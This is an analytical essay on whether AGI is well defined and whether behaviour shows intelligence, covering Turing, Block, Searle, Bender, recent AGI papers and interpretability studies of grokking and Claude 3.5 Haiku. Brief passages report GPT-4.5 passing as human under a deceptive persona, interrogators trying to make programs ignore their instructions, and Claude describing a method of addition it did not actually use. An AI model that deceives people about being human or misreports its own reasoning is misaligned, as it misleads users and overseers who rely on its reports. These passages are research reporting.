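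The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5's 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five parts, one of which scored zero. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of those parts would be 19 per cent. Dividing abilities further would probably reveal more zero scores, in people as well as in machines.

In support of the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. Versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark scores are percentages of puzzles solved, while the two totals are percentages of adult human ability. The profile is more informative than either total because it shows which abilities the model lacked, so a reader can judge whether they are essential.

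### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

All these definitions treat people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues reject this, arguing that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that we think of ourselves as general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us, though it is hard for a machine. We find chess hard, and an ordinary computer running a good program easily beats even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever. People also can't navigate by echolocation as well as bats do.

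Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he argued that the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A brain can be general in this sense without already being good at everything.

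Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Part of Hassabis's claim is easy to accept, since a patient clerk with enough paper can follow any program. But a laptop with enough storage can do the same, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish people from existing computers. The claim that people can learn anything computable is much stronger, because a learner has to find the right program as well as run it.

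Both sides agree that people can learn an enormous variety of things and that nobody can learn everything. They disagree about whether to call this "general". Goldfeder and colleagues think the word matters because it can lead researchers to copy human abilities when machines could be more useful at other things. Their argument is about what to build, and it doesn't make "able to do what people can do" an inconsistent description.

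Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as an alternative goal. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect several specialised systems to achieve more than a single system that does everything, and they favour models that learn to predict how the world behaves over models that predict the next piece of text.

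SAI fits a learner better than a fixed list of skills does, but it shares some of AGI's difficulties. A tester would still have to choose which skills to time, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. SAI also covers every task people can do, so it is as broad as most definitions of AGI, and it sets a higher standard of performance. The Levels framework and Burnell and colleagues judge what a system does and leave its internal design open, so a system could meet a definition of AGI by passing each task to a specialised part of itself.

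### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet used to argue against universal intelligence. In the version for learning, all prediction methods do equally well on average when every possible set of outcomes for the unseen cases is weighted equally.

Two unseen cases are enough to show why. Each has a yes-or-no answer, so there are four possible pairs of answers. The table gives the number of correct predictions for each pair.

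| Prediction | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every predictor averages one correct answer out of two if all four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers count equally. Past experience doesn't help, because the pairs count equally whatever happened before. After a hundred yes answers, a learner that predicts yes twice and one that predicts no twice both still average one correct answer.

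The theorem therefore describes a world in which the past is no guide to the future. In our world, objects keep falling and winters are still colder than summers. If the earlier cases make "yes, yes" 70 per cent likely and each of the other three outcomes 10 per cent likely, predicting yes twice gets 1.6 answers right on average, while predicting no twice gets 0.4. A learner needs some assumptions about the world to use such patterns, but they can be broad, for example that similar things tend to behave alike.

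The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem. It doesn't rule out a single machine that can do everything people do, because human brains are subject to the same theorem and still learn. It also doesn't favour specialists over generalists, since both average one in the table.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a specialist should beat a generalist with the same resources, because resources used for one task are unavailable for another. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have something in common and harm it when they conflict. How often each happens is an empirical question. Even if specialists always did better, a generalist could still perform as well as people do.

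### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to show mathematically that "this system is AGI" has no meaning by itself. In his framework, the claim becomes meaningful only after we specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The system must then satisfy nine axioms:

- Breadth: it does well enough on a large enough share of the tasks.
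- Adaptivity: it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- Transfer: experience of earlier tasks improves its results on new ones.
- Compositionality: if it can do two tasks, it can usually do them in combination without needing vastly more resources.
- Robustness: small changes to a task rarely make its results much worse.
- Autonomy: it can pursue a high-level goal without reprogramming for each task.
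- Tool use: access to tools improves its results.
- Calibration: its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Constraint adherence: it rarely breaks the rules that its users set.

The breadth axiom has this form:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability for a task drawn at random, θ is the pass mark and δ is the permitted failure rate. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system must score at least 0.8 on at least 95 per cent of tasks.

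Majumdar's first theorem states that a system can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he compares a mix containing only a task the system does well with a mix containing only a task it does badly. Whether the system counts as broad does change between the two, but a mix of one task has no breadth in any ordinary sense. He also never checks that the system satisfies the transfer axiom. His general point still holds, though, because a claim that a system is general has to specify the tasks in some way.

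The second theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. The proof adds tasks that the system fails. Suppose the system passes every task in the original mix, and the axiom allows it to fail 5 per cent. If the added tasks make up 1 per cent of the new mix, it still satisfies the axiom. It violates the axiom only if they exceed 5 per cent, and the theorem itself requires a change larger than δ. Arbitrarily small changes can disqualify only a system already at its failure limit.

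The theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar's axiom allows a change to the tasks to make results worse in a certain share of cases, but he concludes that robustness fails if some change makes results worse in any share of cases, however small. That conclusion follows only if the allowed share is zero.

Another theorem limits the expected gap between a system's average score on practice tasks and its score on new tasks from the same mix. With n practice tasks, the expected gap is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it practised. With 100 tasks and I = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. A smaller I lowers this limit, which makes practice results more reliable evidence, but Majumdar infers that they are unreliable when I is small.

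He claims that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no computer program could correctly determine, for every system, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, mainly because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever finish.

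Rice's theorem covers almost any behaviour, including "adds numbers correctly", yet calculators are a coherent idea and a particular calculator can be checked. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". Majumdar's systems also have limited resources, whereas Rice's theorem is about programs that may run for ever. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, testers could in principle find out whether a system passes by running it on each task. If there were too many tasks to run, they could estimate the pass rate from a random sample.

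Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a "category error", and that a system can't improve itself by a method that requires it to confirm its own generality. The forecasts are often vague, but a forecaster can fix that by naming a test. A system trying to improve itself could accept only the changes it can check. Majumdar has a stronger case against describing AGI as a system that "can solve any problem", because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

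### A vague destination

The term AGI can be useful without having a sharp boundary. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared aiming for AGI to travelling to the Bay Area. Someone leaving London can head there without knowing exactly where it ends, and only needs an address later. Similarly, someone asking in 1950 whether AGI was possible didn't need to choose between the 50th and the 90th percentile. A machine that had lasting memory and could do everything people do, at least as well as they do, would meet OpenAI's definition, the Competent level and the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Arguments about whether such a machine can exist don't depend on the exact boundary.

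The comparison becomes less helpful as systems improve. It also assumes that the definitions describe the same thing with slightly different boundaries. Aguilera Briones disagrees, arguing that the Levels framework, the ability profile and Chollet's measure of efficiency in acquiring skills capture "three quantities". A machine that could do almost every human task but needed vast amounts of training for each would do well on the Levels framework but poorly on Chollet's measure.

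In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed settling the definition of AGI before judging any claim that it has arrived. Aguilera Briones scores each definition on five criteria for how well it would work for judging such claims, and also asks who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. These questions matter in practice when a company stands to gain money or contractual rights by announcing AGI.

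As a trial, Aguilera Briones assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance, but not under the Levels framework, the ability profile or Chollet's definition. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the method independently. Still, the trial illustrates how people can agree about what a system does but disagree about whether it is AGI.

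The simplest remedy is to name the test each time.

| Definition | What would meet it | What feasibility then means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Machines that do most economically valuable work better than people, with little supervision | People can build such machines and run them in a real economy, perhaps including robots |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | A system as good as the median skilled adult at most tasks | One system can combine ordinary competence in nearly every field |
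| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities, including lasting memory | A machine can have every basic mental ability of a well-educated adult, though not necessarily the skills for a particular job |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | A system that quickly learns to beat people at any human task, and learns other useful tasks | Machines can learn new skills quickly across at least the whole human range |
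| Solving every problem | Nothing | Logic rules it out |

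## Is intelligent behaviour enough for intelligence?

Most current definitions of AGI are based on what a machine does. A machine could meet all of them, and people could still disagree about whether it is intelligent or only behaves as if it were. Behaviourists about intelligence think no question would remain, because they hold that intelligence is just the capacity to behave intelligently in every situation. People usually trace this view to Turing, although he made a weaker claim.

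### Turing's imitation game

In the game Turing described in 1950, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Turing preferred this question to "Can machines think?" because settling the old one by studying how people use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. The game also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since the interrogator can't see, hear or touch the players. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from us and lose for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He thought we needn't worry about this if some machine did play well, so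 he treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

A machine playing Turing's imitation game may have to hide what it is good at. In one of his sample exchanges, a player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Turing also answered an objection from Ada Lovelace. In her 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, she wrote that the engine could originate nothing and could do only what we know how to order it to do. *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011), a short summary of Turing's essay, treats this as a claim that machines cannot surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from what others taught them. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, because a faulty thermostat can also surprise its owner. The comparison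 with teaching is a better reply. An engineer who programs a machine to learn does not decide everything it will learn, and Turing ended the essay by proposing to educate a machine like a child.

### The 2025 test of GPT-4.5

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Language models reached that level about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a simpler version of the test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, with each participant talking to one partner, either a person or a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent.

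Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the harder, three-party version. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The table shows how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

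| Program | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Without it, GPT-4.5's result fell by half. Jones and Bergen think it doesn't matter whether the model or the writers of the instructions deserve the credit. They call this "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train the same behaviour into the model.

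A program meets Turing's forecast if interrogators choose it as the human at least 30 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.5 would have met it even without the persona. ELIZA, a 1960s program that looks for keywords and returns stock phrases, came within seven percentage points of that threshold, which makes 30 per cent look like a low bar for intelligence. Jones and Bergen used the stricter standard of 50 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing, and included ELIZA to check that interrogators weren't just guessing.

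The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages. The interrogators weren't chosen for skill at detecting machines, and Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies offer rewards for accuracy. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to make the program ignore its instructions. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. A player's lack of knowledge was one of the better reasons for judging it human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a program seems, and is at most one piece of evidence about intelligence.

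### Block's lookup table

A longer test with expert interrogators would remove many of these weaknesses. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even a perfect test of behaviour would not be enough. He first improved the criterion by removing the judge. Judges can be too generous. The inventor of ELIZA reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict, and reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd. On Block's revised account, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He specified a capacity so that the criterion would include people who are paralysed or who prefer to act stupid.

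He then imagined a machine that has this capacity for an hour at a time. Its programmers have written down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side talks sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. Every answer is sensible, but the machine only looks things up, so Lovelace's objection is right in this case. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that whatever intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

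Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block argued that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their minds worked very differently from ours, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they weren't intelligent.

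The table would be enormous. Suppose that a conversation is 1,000 words long and that each word comes from a vocabulary of 30,000. The number of possible sequences is

30,000<sup>1,000</sup> = 10<sup>1,000 × 4.477</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,477</sup>

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, there would not be enough atoms to store every sequence of 18 words. The machine could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the other person might say, but if that person supplies half the words, there would still be about 10<sup>2,239</sup> cases. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, 500 words would allow 10<sup>500</sup> different sequences.

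The table is a counterexample to defining intelligence by behaviour, even though nobody could build it. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, since a definition should also give the right answer about imaginary cases. In a 2026 comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin likewise called the size of the table "beside the point". A behaviourist could exclude the table by adding a condition, for example that the machine must fit inside a building, but this would concede that something besides behaviour matters.

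The size of the table matters more if we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't have stored every possible conversation, so it must produce most of its replies from something far more compact. That rules out the one process that Block showed to be unintelligent. Maudlin answers that language models are unintelligent too, yet give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But whether they are unintelligent is the point in dispute, and we can't settle it with the table alone.

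### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, applies to every program, however it works, and not only to the lookup table. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a program written out in English as a book of rules. People outside push Chinese characters under the door. He follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and pushes other characters back. The replies are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle would not understand a word of the exchange. He would have done everything a computer running the program does, so he concludes that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

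He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are formal: they manipulate symbols according to their shape.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have mostly attacked the premise that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, which the story of the room is meant to support.

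According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does, just as a brain can understand Chinese although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that he would know if anything in his head understood Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that his brain would then be running two minds, and that the English-speaking one could report nothing about the Chinese that the other spoke fluently.

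The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could follow rules for those too, without knowing that some symbols came from a camera and others moved an arm. This answer has some force if the systems reply is wrong, but if that reply is right, Searle's ignorance inside the robot again doesn't show whether the robot as a whole understands.

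In the brain-simulator reply, the program reproduces, neuron by neuron, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one valve for each connection between neurons. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the network would lack the brain's power to cause understanding. Elsewhere he compared simulating understanding to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which doesn't leave anyone wet.

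Whether that comparison works depends on what kind of thing understanding is. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think understanding is like addition, while Searle thinks it is more like a storm. The Chinese room thought experiment can't settle this, because each side describes the room as its own theory requires.

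Our intuitions about Searle's room may also be unreliable. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the 2025 test, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per number to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation per second, a person working by hand would take about 26,000 years to produce one. This doesn't refute Searle, who needs only a possible case. But when we picture a man with a rule book and feel sure that nothing in the room understands, we are picturing something very different from the process Searle describes.

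### Bender on form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender reached a similar conclusion from the way language models learn. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, its marks or sounds, has no way to learn meaning. They defined meaning as the connection between those forms and what speakers want to communicate about the world.

"Climbing towards NLU" gives the example of an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and begins answering one of the islanders in place of the other. It handles small talk well, but then the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to say because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

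In 2021, Bender and other colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot": a system that strings together pieces of language according to how probably they go together, without reference to meaning. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, uses the phrase to set out three claims that can't all be true:

- Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
- Current language models pass it.
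- Current language models are stochastic parrots, which don't think.

Searle and Block would reject the claim that anything that passes the Turing test can think. Rapaport thinks that many experts instead reject the claim that models pass it, because a sufficiently demanding judge would notice what they lack. He also questions whether a description of what happens inside a model can show that its output lacks meaning, since people "at bottom" only fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this somehow produces meaning.

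The octopus argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. People have written a great deal about bears and sticks, so a model trained on most of the internet could give passable advice that the octopus, which had read only two people's messages, could not. But text still leaves things out. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one contributor noted that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributed this to the models learning from written judgments, which leave out reasons that often determine the outcome. Bender's argument would lead us to expect this kind of failure, but more data of the right kind might correct it. The 2020 argument also doesn't cover the many current models that learn from images and sound as well as text.

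Other contributors argued that language models can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen. One reply was that interpolation is hard to define for anything as varied as language. When examples can differ in thousands of ways at once, almost every new one lies outside the range of the old ones, so a model that handles it successfully is extrapolating by the usual definition.

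### Chen and colleagues' case for current models

Rapaport's remaining option is to accept that current models pass and therefore think. The most prominent recent argument for something close to this is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. In it, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego.

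They treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition. They argue that we never look inside people's heads to check for understanding, but infer it from how people talk and solve problems. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. Block's table doesn't refute this kind of inference, because evidence can be strong without making a conclusion certain.

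Johnson, reporting for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any human has reached it. They also hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or humanlike thinking.

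Chen and colleagues devote much of their article to answering objections, and some of their answers are better than others. To critics who say that language models lack a model of the world, they reply that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This standard is too low, because Block's table could answer any question of the form "What would happen if...?" without having a model of anything.

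One reply to the complaint that language models invent facts is that people also have false memories and state them confidently. A critic on Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The comparison with false memories shows that making mistakes is compatible with intelligence, but not that the two kinds of mistake have similar causes.

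Critics also object that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who reached the same level in a year. Under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, the faster learner is more intelligent. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about how language models learn and still disagree about whether the models are intelligent.

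Finally, current models usually act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle at Delphi, which answered questions without choosing its own goals, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner, another contributor to Daily Nous, objects that they assume what they should prove, because general intelligence may well include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Even an oracle that was always right would fail OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires autonomy.

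Some critics reject inferring intelligence from behaviour. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not by itself establish general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the inference to functionalism. But the inference neither requires functionalism nor follows from it. Someone can infer intelligence from behaviour without any theory of what intelligence is, and a functionalist can deny that Block's table is intelligent, on the grounds that its internal states don't do what beliefs and desires do. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities and the answer could be yes for some and no for others.

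### Maudlin on where the behaviour comes from

Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but thinks Chen and colleagues have left out some of the evidence. When a person answers a question well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and each of us knows from our own case what brains can do. We have no such knowledge about a computer. He compares this with recognising fruit in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough, but not if we learn that many people have been making convincing imitations and that this may be one. He argues that it isn't prejudice to ask for better evidence then. Maudlin would more readily accept that an alien made of silicon was intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did rather than been built by engineers.

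Language models learn from human writing, so a model that gives a sensible answer may be reproducing something an intelligent person wrote. That explanation is much less plausible for a person, who has read comparatively little. The same exam result can therefore be stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a model, which is a good objection to treating the two exactly alike.

But knowing where an answer came from changes how much evidence we need, and we may be able to get more. Copying doesn't explain success on a problem unlike anything in the training data, so success there should count for more than success on familiar problems. Another contributor asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself. He said no, because of the lookup table. But the table shows only that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Maudlin himself says we are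 looking for the best explanation, and a lookup table of 10<sup>4,477</sup> conversations is never the best explanation of a real machine's behaviour.

His requirement that a machine produce its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours also needs to be more specific. Block's Martians fail if it means similar in biological detail, but some computer programs may pass if it means only that the machine works out its answers instead of looking them up. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model, much as we can cut open a suspicious apple, but they may disagree about whether, once the mechanism is fully described, the word "intelligence" adds anything to the description.

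### Every task without understanding

Searle's argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. He stipulates that the room gives perfect answers, but objects that nobody in it understands them. If he is right, a computer might still do every job and pass every examination that a person can, and so meet any definition of AGI based on performance. His argument would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires understanding, and then only for machines that are supposed to understand simply because they run the right program. Searle believed that human beings are machines of a kind, and he allowed that people might build an artificial one with the same causal powers as a brain.

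Block's argument is even less of an obstacle. It shows that one imaginary machine isn't intelligent, and leaves open whether others are.

Bender's argument could matter more to engineers, because the octopus in her thought experiment eventually gives bad advice. If text lacks information that some tasks require, a system trained only on text will fail at those tasks, whether or not its successes count as intelligence. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what a machine can do, and a developer who finds such a failure can try other kinds of training data.

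## Can intelligence be explained as a mechanism?

Block argues that his lookup table is unintelligent because of how it produces its answers. Anyone who accepts this will want to know how real systems produce theirs. Neuroscientists study this question in brains, and researchers in a newer field, mechanistic interpretability, study it in artificial neural networks. The networks are much easier to study because researchers can record every unit, change any of them and run the same input again.

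### What an explanation has to contain

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we understand an information-processing system only when we can describe it at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register.

- The task is what the system works out, and why. A cash register adds, because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items.
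- The procedure is how the system represents its information and what steps it takes. A cash register might store prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits and carry.
- The physical parts are whatever carries out the steps, such as toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in a new one.

We often can't infer much about one level from another. Two cash registers can do the same task by different procedures, or follow the same procedure with completely different parts.

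The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver added in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that an explanation should describe what the parts do at each stage and how each stage brings about the next, from a starting condition to a final one. When a signal passes between two neurons, for example, an electrical pulse reaches the end of one cell, calcium flows in, small sacs release a chemical, and the chemical binds to receptors on the next cell. They called an account with gaps in this chain a mechanism sketch. A list of the brain areas active during a game of chess would be a sketch at best, because it doesn't describe what any area does to the others.

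### A network that adds on a clock face

Clock arithmetic wraps around, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

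Nobody had told the network how to add. By studying the strengths of its connections, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure it had learned:

1. Turn each number into an angle, as if it were the position of a hand on a dial. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how far the hand moves for each hour.
2. Combine the two angles by the rules that schools teach in trigonometry:
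   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, turn the hand back by c and calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is correct, because the hand has returned to its starting point, and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Do this on several dials with different values of k, add the results, and choose the answer with the highest total.

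The main network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One dial would be enough in theory, but on a single dial a wrong answer can come very close to the right one. This table shows the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 50. It counts the dials equally, although the network gives some more weight than others.

| Dial (k) | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
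| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first dial, 45 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The other dials separate them.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula for a single dial, and replacing those neurons with their formulas left the network's accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five dials from the output made the network's errors much larger. The five dials accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the output. The rest probably wasn't part of how the network added, because removing it made the errors smaller.

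This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels. It also showed that the dials formed gradually, well before the network suddenly improved on unseen pairs. For thousands of passes, the network was replacing memorised answers with a general procedure, but its scores barely changed.

The account covers one network and one task, and it took a great deal of manual work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums. One rival procedure, nicknamed "pizza", uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that formulas for the clock procedure account for 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial pizza output, and that pizza formulas also fit an artificial clock output well. A good statistical fit is therefore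 weak evidence for one procedure over the other, and the checks on individual neurons matter more.

### Addition and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models are far larger, and a single neuron usually contributes to several unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the model, using 30 million units called features. Many features are active only for one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others as the model responded to a particular prompt. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The substitute only approximates the model, so each trace is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested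 by changing activity inside the original model.

Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses something like a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

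The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in places with no visible sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a general function and is not just part of a memorised answer to 36 + 59.

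Although language models write one word or part of a word at a time, Claude appears to consider possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and its earlier words changed to lead naturally to that ending. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same stage, and the line ended with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time.

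Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the plan. They say the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples from these successes. The method also copies the model's attention, the process that moves information between words, without explaining it. The results show that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often it plans in general.

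### Words that a model has in mind but does not write

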